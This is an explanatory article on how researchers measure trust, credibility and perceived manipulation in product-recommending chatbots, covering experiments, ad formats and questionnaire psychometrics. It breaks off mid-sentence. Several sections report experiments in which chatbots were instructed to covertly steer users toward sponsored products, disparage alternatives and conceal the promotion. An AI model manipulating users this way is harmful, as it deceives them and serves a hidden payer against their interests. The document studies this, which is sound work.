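# Measuring trust and perceived manipulation in chatbots that recommend products

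## What these studies try to measure

A commercial chatbot is a conversational AI system that recommends products while its operator has a financial interest in what the user chooses. Researchers study how people respond to such systems mostly by experiment. They ask participants to rate the chatbot and say whether they felt manipulated, check whether they noticed any promotion, and record which product they picked. All of this work faces the difficulty that people cannot report an influence they did not notice.

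In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) set a chatbot named ReadMentorAI to sell Haruki Murakami's *Kafka on the Shore* to some participants and his *Norwegian Wood* to others. One participant told the chatbot that love was a good theme for a novel but that love triangles held little appeal. The chatbot replied that it understood and proposed *Kafka on the Shore* as a better fit. The reply was courteous and gave a reason, which may even have been a good one, but nothing in the wording shows that the chatbot had been set to sell that book.

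No publisher paid for that recommendation. In this field, a product counts as "sponsored" if someone paid to promote it or if the researchers treat it as though someone had.

### Three forms of promotion

The simplest form of advertising in a chatbot is a labelled ad that is separate from the answer, so users can skip it. OpenAI illustrates this with a ChatGPT conversation about planning a potluck dinner. Below ChatGPT's tips is a card marked as sponsored, which offers an enchilada kit and lists its price and cooking time.

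A chatbot can also promote a product through its position alone. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), American e-book readers chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of which the software had randomly picked as the sponsored book. In the Chat–Placement version of the experiment, the sponsored book came first in a swipeable row, and the chatbot described every book neutrally, using the catalogue's own text. The researchers found almost no difference between the language used to describe sponsored books and the rest.

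The third form is persuasion written into the answer. Salvi and colleagues kept the same screen and row of books, but instructed the chatbot to nudge people towards the sponsored title. Its descriptions of sponsored books then ran 67 words longer, on average, than its descriptions of the others. They were full of superlatives and linked the books to tastes the reader had mentioned. The chatbot also played down the other books, sometimes with a caveat or warning and sometimes with a description so flat that it gave no reason to be interested. It rarely gave outright false praise, but it often made plausible claims that nobody could confirm from the catalogue. A fact-checker reading one description at a time would miss much of this, because the slant is in how differently the chatbot treats the five books.

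*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the third form outside shopping. The study's chatbot inserted brands into its replies while people were writing stories, planning meals or drafting cover letters. People doing these tasks have less reason than shoppers to expect talk about products. Promotion inside the answer is a "blended advertisement", whether or not the user came to buy something.

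Labelling a promotion is different from separating it from the answer. Both research teams also tested versions with the word "Sponsored" on the screen, but the promotion stayed inside the answer. Neither team tested the arrangement OpenAI describes, in which a labelled card appears under an answer that the advertiser has not influenced.

### What commercial chatbots do in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheap "Go" tier. It has since expanded to many other countries, and in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) it reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion. The standard format is a card below the answer. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* that by November ChatGPT was also showing advertisements while users waited for it to generate an image. In September, OpenAI announced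 in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of a third format, which lets users click an advertisement to start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors.

OpenAI's central promise is what it calls "answer independence". According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements do not influence answers and are always labelled and visually separate from them. According to the help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers cannot shape or rank its responses, and ChatGPT by default cannot see which advertisement is on the screen. A survey of users could not confirm or refute these claims about how answers are produced, because that would take access to the system.

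Google places ads closer to the answer. AI Mode, its conversational search product, shows listings marked "Sponsored" alongside its recommendations. In October 2026 Google announced that it was expanding these ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) documents a 6 November conversation in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases followed two of the turns.

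The more interesting cases for a researcher are two ad formats that Google was testing, according to *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). One places a paid entry in the list of recommendations that AI Mode gives, such as a list of language apps for a trip. In the other, Google's Gemini model writes the ad to suit the user's question. Both carry the "Sponsored" label and include what Google calls an independent explanation of the product, written by Gemini. Despite the label, much of the separation between ads and advice is gone, because the user reads an AI's account of a paid product in the middle of an AI's advice.

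Google is also preparing to put ads in its Gemini app, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026). *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an early 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, notes that Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus already carry ads.

None of the ad formats that OpenAI and Google describe puts an unlabelled sales pitch inside the answer. Experiments on unlabelled ads blended into answers are therefore evidence about what an operator could do with current models, but only indirect evidence about what people see when they open ChatGPT.

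### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "trust" to mean several things that researchers need to distinguish. Trust itself is an attitude, the user's sense that the chatbot will serve them well. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a shopping assistant is trustworthy if it actually picks products competently and on the user's behalf. Reliance is an action, such as choosing the book the chatbot suggested.

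The e-book experiment includes all three. Before participants shopped, Salvi and colleagues asked them how far they trusted recommendations from AI. The researchers knew whether the chatbot was working for the sponsor because they had written its instructions. They also recorded which book each person took. This is an imperfect sign of reliance, since some people would have chosen the same book anyway.

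Users' trust in a chatbot, their willingness to follow its recommendations, and the independence of those recommendations can each change without the others. A shopper who distrusts a chatbot may still accept its first suggestion because the purchase is small and they have little time. Another may trust it completely but ignore its suggestion of a book they have already read. If a company starts slipping paid products into its chatbot's answers and trust ratings hold steady, users have failed to notice a change they had good reason to care about. If the answers had stayed honest, the same ratings would be good news. OpenAI reports "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its advertisements, but interpreting that result requires separate evidence of whether the chatbot's answers are independent.

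### Being manipulated and feeling manipulated

Philosophers and lawyers define manipulation in several ways, but here it roughly means covert or unfair influence on someone's choice for another party's benefit. Whether a chatbot manipulates a user is a separate question from whether the user feels manipulated, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The user feels manipulated | The user does not feel manipulated |
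|---|---|---|
| The chatbot manipulates | It gushes over one book and finds fault with the other four. The buyer notices, and later names the promoted title. | It has instructions to promote one book and to hide the fact. The buyer takes that book and reports no bias. |
| The chatbot does not manipulate | A ChatGPT user gets an ordinary answer that names a brand, and suspects that the brand paid for it. | A chatbot with no advertising instructions helps with a cover letter. The user sees nothing odd, and there is nothing odd to see. |

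The examples in the top row follow the design of Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, which had participants of both kinds. The cover letter is one of the tasks Tang and colleagues set, and some of their participants did it with a chatbot that had no advertising.

The suspicious ChatGPT user is a real example. Schneier on Security described "rampant speculation" among users who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's responses, after OpenAI had announced its advertising test but before the test had begun. If OpenAI's account of its product is accurate, those users were wrong, but nobody outside the company could find out. In an experiment, the researchers know which row a participant belongs in because they assigned the participant to it.

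A questionnaire can show only whether people felt manipulated. Someone whom the chatbot steered without their noticing will give the same answers as someone it left alone. If an operator gets better at concealing the steering and changes nothing else, a smaller share of people will say they felt manipulated, and anyone who has only the survey will conclude that the chatbot has become more honest.

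The top row describes what the chatbot did, which is not quite the same as how it affected the user. Some people who took a sponsored book after a sales pitch would have taken it without one, and no measure can identify them. An experiment can only estimate how much the pitch changed the choices of a whole group.

### How the experiments work

Most questions about attitudes are rating items, which ask participants to mark on a scale how far they agree with a statement. Salvi and colleagues used a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") for four items on attitudes to AI, and Tang and colleagues used 7-point scales for qualities such as credibility and neutrality. Researchers usually average several items into one score. If agreeing with one statement indicates the opposite attitude from agreeing with the rest, they reverse its score first. For example, a 5 on a 5-point scale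 for "I worry about AI's influence on my decisions" would be averaged as a 1.

Answers like these are self-reports, in which people describe their own perceptions, feelings or intentions. A behavioural measure records what people do, such as which book they select, whether they keep it when offered a dollar instead, or whether they click on a link. Behaviour is harder to fake and does not depend on the person having noticed anything, but it does not show why the person acted. Someone might click on a "Sponsored" link out of interest in the product or out of irritation at finding an advertisement there.

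To measure the effect of promotion, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the chatbot, called conditions. This spreads sceptics, bargain hunters and people in a bad mood roughly evenly across the groups, so a large difference in the results most likely comes from the chatbot. This reasoning applies only to people who were randomized together. Salvi and colleagues ran their placement and open persuasion conditions from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the conditions with a label or with concealment from 9 to 11 February. Comparing labelled with unlabelled persuasion therefore means comparing participants from different months. OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February. It is impossible to tell from the data whether this news made anyone warier. It may well have had no effect, but random assignment does not rule one out.

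A control group goes through the same procedure without the thing under study. In Tang and colleagues' study, the control group was the 57 of 179 participants who used a chatbot with no advertising instructions. The e-book experiment had no promotion-free group, but it didn't need one to measure choices. The software made a random fifth of the displayed books sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and the researchers could compare their results with that figure. Researchers can't calculate a baseline like this for feelings. Some people will call any chatbot pushy, and without a control group researchers can't know how many. A finding that, say, a third of users felt manipulated by an advertising chatbot would then be almost impossible to interpret.

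Even with random assignment and a good control group, a score may not reflect the concept it is named after. The degree to which it does is its construct validity. The e-book experiment averaged four attitude items: trust in AI's recommendations, comfort with AI assistants, concern about AI's influence on decisions, and trust in new AI technology. The concern item is reverse-scored, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 2 becomes a 4. A participant who answers 5, 5, 5 and 3 therefore averages 3.5, and so does one who answers 3, 4, 2 and 3. That is almost exactly the mean for the whole sample. Yet the first participant trusts AI's recommendations fully and is very worried about its influence, while the second is lukewarm about the recommendations and hardly worried. Salvi and colleagues call the score "AI attitudes", which is broad enough to cover both participants. The name "trust" would have been much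 harder to defend.

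## Questionnaires for credibility, helpfulness and neutrality

Researchers who want to measure trust in a chatbot can write their own items or use a published questionnaire. Using a published one makes it easier to compare studies. But psychologists and engineers wrote most of the available questionnaires about other subjects, such as automated aircraft, managers, celebrities or robots. It matters a great deal whose interests a commercial chatbot serves, a question that may not matter much for those other subjects.

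### The trust in automation scale

As Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues note in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), the most commonly used questionnaire for trust in AI is a 12-item scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Participants rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust or something related, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system".

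The scale comes from research for the US Air Force, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They wanted to predict whether operators, such as pilots, would rely on automation. First, 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people judged the similarity of every pair among 30 of those words. Ten of these people did so with automated systems in mind, and the researchers used their judgements to sort the words into groups. Each group became a statement, such as "The system is reliable", which represents a group that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love".

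Participants in the research that Jian and co-authors used to develop their trust scale did not rate an actual machine. Expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires, say it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements during the scale's development. Jian and co-authors called for later experiments to validate the scale. They suggested making a system perform worse and checking that its ratings fell, which would test whether the scale detects incompetence but not whether it detects a conflict of interest.

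### Scales written for shopping advice

Long before chatbots, shopping sites had software that asked customers what they wanted and suggested products. The title of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* refers to software that helps buyers choose but also steers them on a seller's behalf. Its examples include Amazon's "Your Store" and General Motors' "Auto Choice Advisor".

Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, adapted a theory of trust between people to software that recommends products. They divided trust into three beliefs about the agent. Competence is the belief that it can work out what the shopper needs and find it, benevolence that it acts in the shopper's interest, and integrity that it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles. Their questionnaire has eleven items, five for competence and three for each of the others. One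 benevolence item is about whether the agent puts the shopper's interest first, and one integrity item is about whether its recommendations are unbiased.

The three beliefs depend on different things. A laboratory experiment in *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (Wang and Benbasat, 2016) found that the quality of the advice, the effort of using the agent and the restrictiveness of its method affected only the competence belief, while how transparent the agent seemed affected all three. A company could therefore raise its chatbot's competence score by improving its advice, without convincing users that the chatbot acts in their interest.

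Benevolence and integrity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Wang's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, found that an agent seemed more benevolent when it explained why it did something. A chatbot working for a seller can also explain itself, as ReadMentorAI did when it gave a reason for proposing *Kafka on the Shore*. *Effects of Sponsorship Disclosure on Perceived Integrity of Biased Recommendation Agents* found that disclosing sponsorship made a biased agent seem more transparent, which raised its perceived integrity. Users reasonably gave the agent credit for admitting its bias, but it was still biased, so a researcher who reads the integrity score as a measure of impartiality will reach the wrong conclusion.

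Other questionnaires measure perceived motives differently. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), participants rated statements adapted from a measure of trust in managers, including "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Someone might reject that statement because robots have no concerns, regardless of who paid for this one. Participants in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) rated how selfish their adviser had been when putting together a course schedule. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used ten items about an AI fact-checker, including one on whether people developed the system to act in the user's best interest. That last wording seems best suited to a commercial chatbot, because the company, not the software, has the conflict of interest.

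### Scales for recommenders, endorsers and robots

Pearl Pu, Li Chen and Rong Hu designed ResQue (2011) to evaluate how people experience a recommender system, from the quality of its suggestions to their intention to buy. CRS-Que (2024), by Yucheng Jin, Chen and colleagues, extends it to conversational recommenders, with items such as how well the chatbot understood the user and how human it seemed. Both questionnaires are good for measuring helpfulness but weak on motives, because a shopper can accurately rate a sponsored suggestion as relevant, clear and useful.

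Advertising researchers usually treat credibility as a combination of expertise and trustworthiness. Roobina Ohanian's scale (1990) adds attractiveness. Participants answer each item by marking a point between two opposite words. She wrote the scale for celebrity endorsers, who audiences generally know are paid. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues used the same format for the Godspeed questionnaire (2009), which measures how humanlike, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems.

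| Questionnaire | Items | Content closest to a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation (Jian and colleagues) | 12 | "The system behaves in an underhanded manner"; "The system has integrity" |
| Trust in recommendation agents (Benbasat and Wang) | 11 | Putting the shopper's interest first; unbiased recommendations |
| ResQue | 32 | General trust in the recommender |
| CRS-Que | ResQue's topics plus conversation | General trust in the chatbot |
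| Ohanian's source credibility scale | 15 word pairs | Honest–dishonest; sincere–insincere |
| Godspeed | 24 word pairs | Nothing on motives; the nearest pair is responsible–irresponsible |

A friendly, articulate chatbot that favours companies that pay it could score very highly on Godspeed. Scores on the first two questionnaires and on Ohanian's trustworthiness subscale can reflect a conflict of interest if the participant suspects one.

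### How a single total hides sponsorship

Suppose a chatbot starts promoting a sponsored phone. Shoppers notice, and each rates the chatbot one point lower on each of Benbasat and Wang's six benevolence and integrity items. If they don't change their ratings on the five competence items, the average of the eleven falls by 6/11, or about 0.55 of a point. But a sales pitch can also make a chatbot sound well informed. If the same shoppers rate it 1.2 points higher on each competence item, the average stays the same, and a researcher who looks only at the total will conclude that sponsorship did no harm.

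Trust scores can fall sharply when people know that companies paid to influence a recommendation. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had Americans read a short story about an AI system and then complete the 12-item trust in automation scale. In one story, an assistant helped customers choose a phone plan. In one version, companies had paid for higher places on its list, the assistant did not disclose this, and the customer bought an unnecessarily expensive plan. In the other, the assistant ranked plans by quality, regardless of sponsorship. The paid assistant scored 2.83 out of 7 and the honest one 5.09, and about 45 people read each version.

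That is a huge difference, but readers learned from the story that there was a hidden payment and that the customer had lost money. A real shopper may never learn either fact. Some of the drop may also be a reaction to the bad result rather than the bad motive.

The total score also doesn't show what went wrong. In another of the team's studies, the phone assistant was merely incompetent and scored 3.38 after recommending a plan with poor reception and too little data. When McGrath and colleagues repeated both experiments with a three-item version of the scale, the incompetent assistant scored 2.66 and the paid one 2.92, so a score of 2.8 could belong to either.

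In the short version from McGrath and colleagues, participants rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and whether they can trust it. None of the three items mentions honesty or intentions. The researchers inferred that performance matters most when users decide whether to trust an AI. But they picked the statements that correlated best with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to follow the assistant's advice. Broad statements tend to correlate well with both, which weakens the inference.

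Measuring trust and distrust separately can show differences that a combined score hides. *Effects of Recommendation Neutrality and Sponsorship Disclosure on Trust vs. Distrust* reports laboratory experiments in the United States and Hong Kong on recommendation agents biased towards sponsors. Users' trust in a biased agent rose when it both disclosed the sponsorship and explained its unsponsored recommendations, but their distrust did not fall significantly. Researchers who measured only trust would have concluded that these steps had undone the damage caused by the bias.

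### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Every rating contains some noise, because people misread statements or hesitate between a 4 and a 5. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is not random error. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how closely the items of a scale agree with one another. For k items, after reversing the scores of any negative ones, the standardized version is

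α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

where r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies this average lay between 0.48 and 0.65, depending on the product and on which item they left out. With 12 items and an average of 0.57, the formula gives 6.84 / 7.27, or 0.94, which is the alpha they reported. Their three-item version had an alpha of 0.97. To get that from only three items, the average correlation has to be about 0.91, so participants were treating the three statements as almost the same question.

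A high alpha does not show that a scale measures one thing, though researchers often cite it as evidence of this. For example, a 12-item scale might have six items about competence and six about motives, with correlations of 0.6 between items in the same set and zero between items in different sets. Of the 66 possible pairs, 30 are within a set, so the average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82. Most researchers would call that good, although the total score mixes two unrelated opinions. Adding items also raises alpha if the average correlation stays the same, so 12 items that correlate at only 0.3 have an alpha of 0.84.

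Low reliability makes real differences look smaller. Researchers often express the difference between two groups as d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Random error leaves the gap roughly where it was but widens the spread, so

observed d = true d × √reliability

If sponsorship truly lowers trust by half a standard deviation, a scale with a reliability of 0.94 will show a difference of about 0.48, and one with a reliability of 0.5 will show about 0.35. A study using the second scale needs nearly twice as many participants to detect the effect with the same power. Low reliability could matter for a short subscale on motives, but many trust scales have alphas above 0.9, and for them noise is a smaller problem than asking about the wrong thing.

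### Agreement bias and reverse-worded items

The shrinkage formula accounts only for random error, but some errors are systematic. Some people, for example, tend to agree with whatever statement they read (agreement bias), so a questionnaire containing only positive statements about a chatbot will overstate their trust.

Reverse-worded items are the usual remedy for participants who agree too readily with every statement. If a participant rates every statement on the automation scale one point too high, the seven trust items raise the total by seven points and the five distrust items, once reversed, lower it by five. The average therefore rises by only 2/12, or 0.17 of a point. It would rise by a full point if all the items were worded positively.

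A drawback of negative statements is that people misread them. One item in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reads "The AI system is NOT truthful in providing information to me". The capitals are justified because a satisfied user who overlooks "NOT" will answer at the wrong end of the scale.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found evidence that the original version of the automation scale skews ratings towards the positive. An average slightly above the midpoint is therefore poor evidence that users trust a chatbot. Comparing two groups who filled in the same form is safer, as long as the skew affects both equally.

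### Do trust and distrust belong on one scale?

A questionnaire's factor structure describes which item ratings rise and fall together across people. If people who rate a chatbot as more competent also tend to rate it as more honest, a single underlying dimension, or factor, may account for all their answers. If the two kinds of rating vary separately, the questionnaire has at least two factors and should be scored with at least two separate scores.

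Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension because their ratings correlated at about −0.95. But that correlation is across words, so it means that words people associate strongly with trust, such as "loyalty", are words they dissociate from distrust. It does not rule out that a person might trust a chatbot's facts about cameras but distrust its reasons for mentioning a brand.

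Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on people judging AI. Each of their 1,485 American participants watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

The researchers then compared a one-factor model of the answers with a model that separates trust from distrust. They judged the models partly by the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.95, and an error measure, RMSEA, which should be below 0.06. The one-factor model missed both thresholds, with a CFI of 0.887 and an RMSEA of 0.157. The two-factor model met the CFI threshold at 0.952 but missed the RMSEA threshold at 0.103. Alpha, the reliability measure, was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, so checking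 reliability alone would not have revealed the poor fit. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report two scores and never a single total. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but kept the total because its alpha was high.

Across all the videos, people's trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. This overstates how closely the two are related, because it combines ratings of good and bad systems, and a terrible system will lower trust and raise distrust in nearly everyone. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation is about −0.46, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. A shopper could therefore have a fair amount of both trust and distrust.

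Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors might just reflect how people handle negative wording, since all five distrust items are negative statements. They point out that distrust was more closely linked than trust to unpleasant emotions, and trust more closely linked to pleasant ones. This is some evidence that trust and distrust are distinct, but people who readily endorse negative statements might also readily report negative feelings. Settling the question would require adding positively worded distrust items and negatively worded trust items, then checking whether items group by wording or by what they are meant to measure.

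Splitting the score also has a drawback. The trust items are now all favourable and the distrust items all unfavourable, so nothing offsets agreement bias within either score. A person who agrees with every item will appear to have both high trust and high distrust, which is the mixed attitude the split is supposed to reveal.

A high distrust score also doesn't necessarily mean that participants suspected dishonesty. The chatbot that got its facts wrong had no hidden sponsor, but it scored 4.81 on distrust, compared with 2.31 for the accurate one. To find out whether participants suspected a commercial motive, researchers have to look at individual items or ask about the motive directly.

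### Other recent tests

Newer trust scales differ in their number of factors. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 336 people completed a seven-item scale of trust in large language models, and the items formed a single factor. One item is "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people." *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents 27 pairs of opposites that form two factors, one for reasoned trust (alpha = 0.98) and one for emotional trust (alpha = 0.96). *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) surveyed 479 people and found support for three factors, labelled instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust. The three-factor model fit better than a one-factor model (CFI = 0.985 versus 0.881), and alphas for the three factors ranged from 0.727 to 0.869.

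These results don't necessarily conflict, because a factor analysis can only group the statements that researchers include. A scale with no items about motives can't produce a factor for motives.

Two studies that did include such items found that benevolence and integrity group together, while competence is separate. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale meant to cover all three, but benevolence and integrity correlated so highly (0.966) that they were merged. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four factors, including one that combined benevolence and integrity and another for competence. If shoppers think the same way, researchers can report one score for ability and one for motives. However, none of these studies was about buying products, and payment from a sponsor might separate beliefs about benevolence and integrity. A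 shopper could think that a chatbot with a clear "Sponsored" label is honest but doubt that it has their interests at heart.

Studies that use only part of a scale can't rely on tests of the full scale. For example, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measured trust in a chatbot using three of the 12 items in the automation trust scale. That may be adequate for its purpose, but its averages can't be compared with those from the full scale, and the published factor structure doesn't apply to the shortened version.

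### What "neutral" means to the person answering

Trust scales cover sponsorship unevenly, so another option is to ask people directly whether the chatbot was neutral, as Tang and colleagues did as part of a 15-item questionnaire. Perceived neutrality, the judgement that a chatbot is impartial between products, is more relevant to sponsorship than trust or likeability, but the word "neutral" is itself a difficulty.

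Some users will take "neutral" to mean calm and polite. In Salvi and colleagues' placement condition, the chatbot used neutral language but did not order the books neutrally, so a participant who called it neutral would have been only partly right.

Some users will take "neutral" to mean balanced, with good and bad points for each product. A chatbot can meet that standard and still choose mild faults for a sponsored phone and serious ones for its rivals. Others will think a neutral chatbot has no opinions. By that definition, an independent adviser who says "buy the second one" is not neutral, although the shopper may have wanted a clear recommendation. Still others will take the word to mean that nobody has paid to influence the answer. Researchers most want to know this, but it is the meaning users are least able to judge.

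"Unbiased" is only a little better, since a chatbot that favours cheap phones because the user asked for them is biased in a sense. More specific statements would help. Participants could rate whether the chatbot held every product to the same standard and, separately, whether it would have made the same recommendation if no company had paid. However, the second statement introduces the idea of payment to people who may not have thought of it. Scales of persuasion knowledge, which measure awareness of a persuasion attempt, run the same risk.

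Before the main experiment, researchers can easily check how people interpret "neutral" by asking a few dozen of them to explain it in their own words. Without this check, an average can be misleading. If half the participants judge the chatbot's tone and give it a 6, and the other half judge its commercial independence and give it a 2, the study will report a neutrality score of 4 out of 7, even though no participant chose a 4.

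## An experiment with advertisements hidden in chatbot answers

The 15-item questionnaire that asked people about neutrality comes from an experiment at the University of Michigan. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked products into its answers, gave it to people who believed they were testing its personality, and asked what they thought of it. When the chatbot used the stronger of two AI models, people who got unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and more helpful than people who got none. The result is striking, but it comes from short rating scales and groups of about 30 people.

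The preprint came out in September 2024, and the journal version, *Ads That Talk Back* by Tang, Sun and colleagues, followed in December 2025. A few numbers differ between the two versions. The researchers presented the journal version's main figures in March 2026 at a conference of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

### How the chatbot advertised

Participants used a website that looked like ChatGPT. Software sorted each conversation into one of 576 narrow topics and randomly picked one of ten products for that topic, to imitate an auction between advertisers. The full list held 6,556 products, brands and organizations, none of them paid placements. The AI model also wrote a profile of the user from the conversation, including guesses about traits such as age, occupation and personality.

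The model then received instructions to appeal to the user, mention the chosen product subtly and favourably when the topic allowed, link to it whenever possible, and tailor the promotion to the user's profile. In the control groups, its only instruction was to be a helpful AI assistant.

The chatbot's product mentions ranged from ordinary to absurd. When a user asked for a diet and exercise routine, the chatbot could suggest the calorie-tracking app MyFitnessPal, as a human adviser might. But when a teacher asked for help with a cover letter, the chatbot wrote a passage in which the applicant praised the design tool Canva, which the teacher later singled out as a problem. Tang and colleagues had set the advertising frequency to its maximum, and products came up an average of 7.87 times per conversation.

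### Six groups and ten steps

The experiment used two models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, and had three conditions. In the labelled condition, a small blue "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened a box that listed the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them.

| | No advertisements | Unlabelled advertisements | Labelled advertisements |
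|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 people | 31 people | 28 people |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 people | 30 people | 30 people |

These groups add up to 176 people, although both versions of the study give the total as 179. The researchers recruited 200 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $5 each. They removed 21 for reasons such as finishing in under 15 minutes, not using the chatbot, or withdrawing after learning the study's purpose. Of those who remained, 173 had used ChatGPT before.

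The recruitment message said that the researchers were assessing the chatbot's personality. The consent form repeated this, though it also warned that they might withhold some information until the end. Each participant then went through the same ten steps:

1. Consent to the study.
2. Open the chatbot's website and enter a key, which triggered random assignment to a group.
3. Do three set tasks with the chatbot's help.
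4. Do a fourth task of their own choice.
5. Use the chatbot freely for three minutes.
6. Rate the chatbot and answer six open questions about it.
7. Answer questions about advertising and manipulation.
8. Give details such as education and occupation.
9. Read what the study had concealed, with the option of withdrawing.
10. Collect a completion code.

The software drew the three set tasks at random, one from each of three lists of four. For example, a participant might review a film or book, plan a weekend away and draft a cover letter. Participants were supposed to spend about two minutes on each task, and they used the chatbot for only about 11 minutes in all. They gave their ratings before the researchers asked them anything about advertising.

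### The fifteen statements

Tang and colleagues grouped the fifteen statements, each rated from 1 to 7, into five scores.

| Score | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | "The chatbot provided reliable responses" | "The chatbot made up information that was not real"; "The chatbot provided false information" | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness | "The chatbot adequately addressed my request"; "The chatbot gave helpful responses" | "The chatbot gave a response that did not aid me" | 0.67 |
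| Convincingness | "The chatbot's responses changed my mind"; "The chatbot provided convincing responses" | "I was skeptical of the chatbot's responses" | 0.32 |
| Relevance | "The chatbot's suggestions addressed my questions"; "The chatbot gave relevant responses" | "The chatbot gave responses that were not useful" | 0.69 |
| Neutrality | "The chatbot gave impartial and unbiased responses"; "The chatbot gave neutral (fair) responses" | "The chatbot provided opinionated responses" | 0.42 |

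Two of the three statements in the credibility score are about false or invented information, and the third is about reliability. None is about the chatbot's motives. Recommending MyFitnessPal to someone on a diet involves no false information, so a chatbot with hidden advertising could deserve a 7. The finding that hidden advertising made the chatbot "more credible" means roughly that people thought it was more accurate.

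Helpfulness and relevance are hard to tell apart because a response that "did not aid me" counts against helpfulness, while one that was "not useful" counts against relevance.

The convincingness statements have the opposite problem, because they are about quite different things. Someone who wants a weekend itinerary has no opinion for the chatbot to change, so they could find every answer convincing and still rate "changed my mind" a 1.

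How "opinionated" a chatbot seems depends heavily on the task. About a quarter of participants had to review a film or book they had enjoyed, and a good review contains opinions. A chatbot that did this task well would score lower on neutrality, whether or not it was advertising anything.

### Higher ratings for hidden advertisements

The group that got unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o gave the highest ratings of all six groups for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance, and for a set of words from the Godspeed questionnaire, such as "friendly" and "competent". It did not give the highest rating for neutrality. GPT-4o scored lower on every measure with labelled advertisements than with unlabelled ones, but it still scored higher on credibility and helpfulness than GPT-4o without advertisements.

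Tang and colleagues present these ratings as charts and give no averages in the text. The significance tests in the appendix are all about participants' written answers, so the preprint does not establish that the differences in ratings are larger than chance would produce. The group that came top on five measures may have done so by chance. One of the six groups has to come top on each measure, even if the groups don't really differ. People who like a chatbot also tend to rate it highly on everything, so a group that happens to contain a few more enthusiasts will probably lead on several measures at once.

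If the difference is real, it may be because some participants mistook the product links for references, as Tang and colleagues suggest. One participant wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources", and others also took the links as a sign of credibility. Only 7 participants clicked on any link in the answers, so hardly anyone found out where the links led.

This is a plausible explanation, and it weakens the claim that people preferred the advertising itself. The advertising chatbot differed from the control chatbot in at least three ways besides mentioning products: it was instructed to appeal to the user, had a profile of the user, and added links. Any of these could have raised its ratings. To separate their effects from the effect of advertising, the researchers would have needed another control group whose chatbot had the same profile and instruction but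 linked to pages that nobody was promoting.

It is less likely that the advertising instructions made the answers better. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers from a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with and without the advertising instructions. The answers with the instructions scored lower in every category. However, the advertising version in this test did not use profiles, and personalization may be what the human participants liked.

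### How noise affects the neutrality score

The alphas in the table are low, and two of them are very low. Rearranging the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives the average correlation between a scale's items. For the three neutrality items it is

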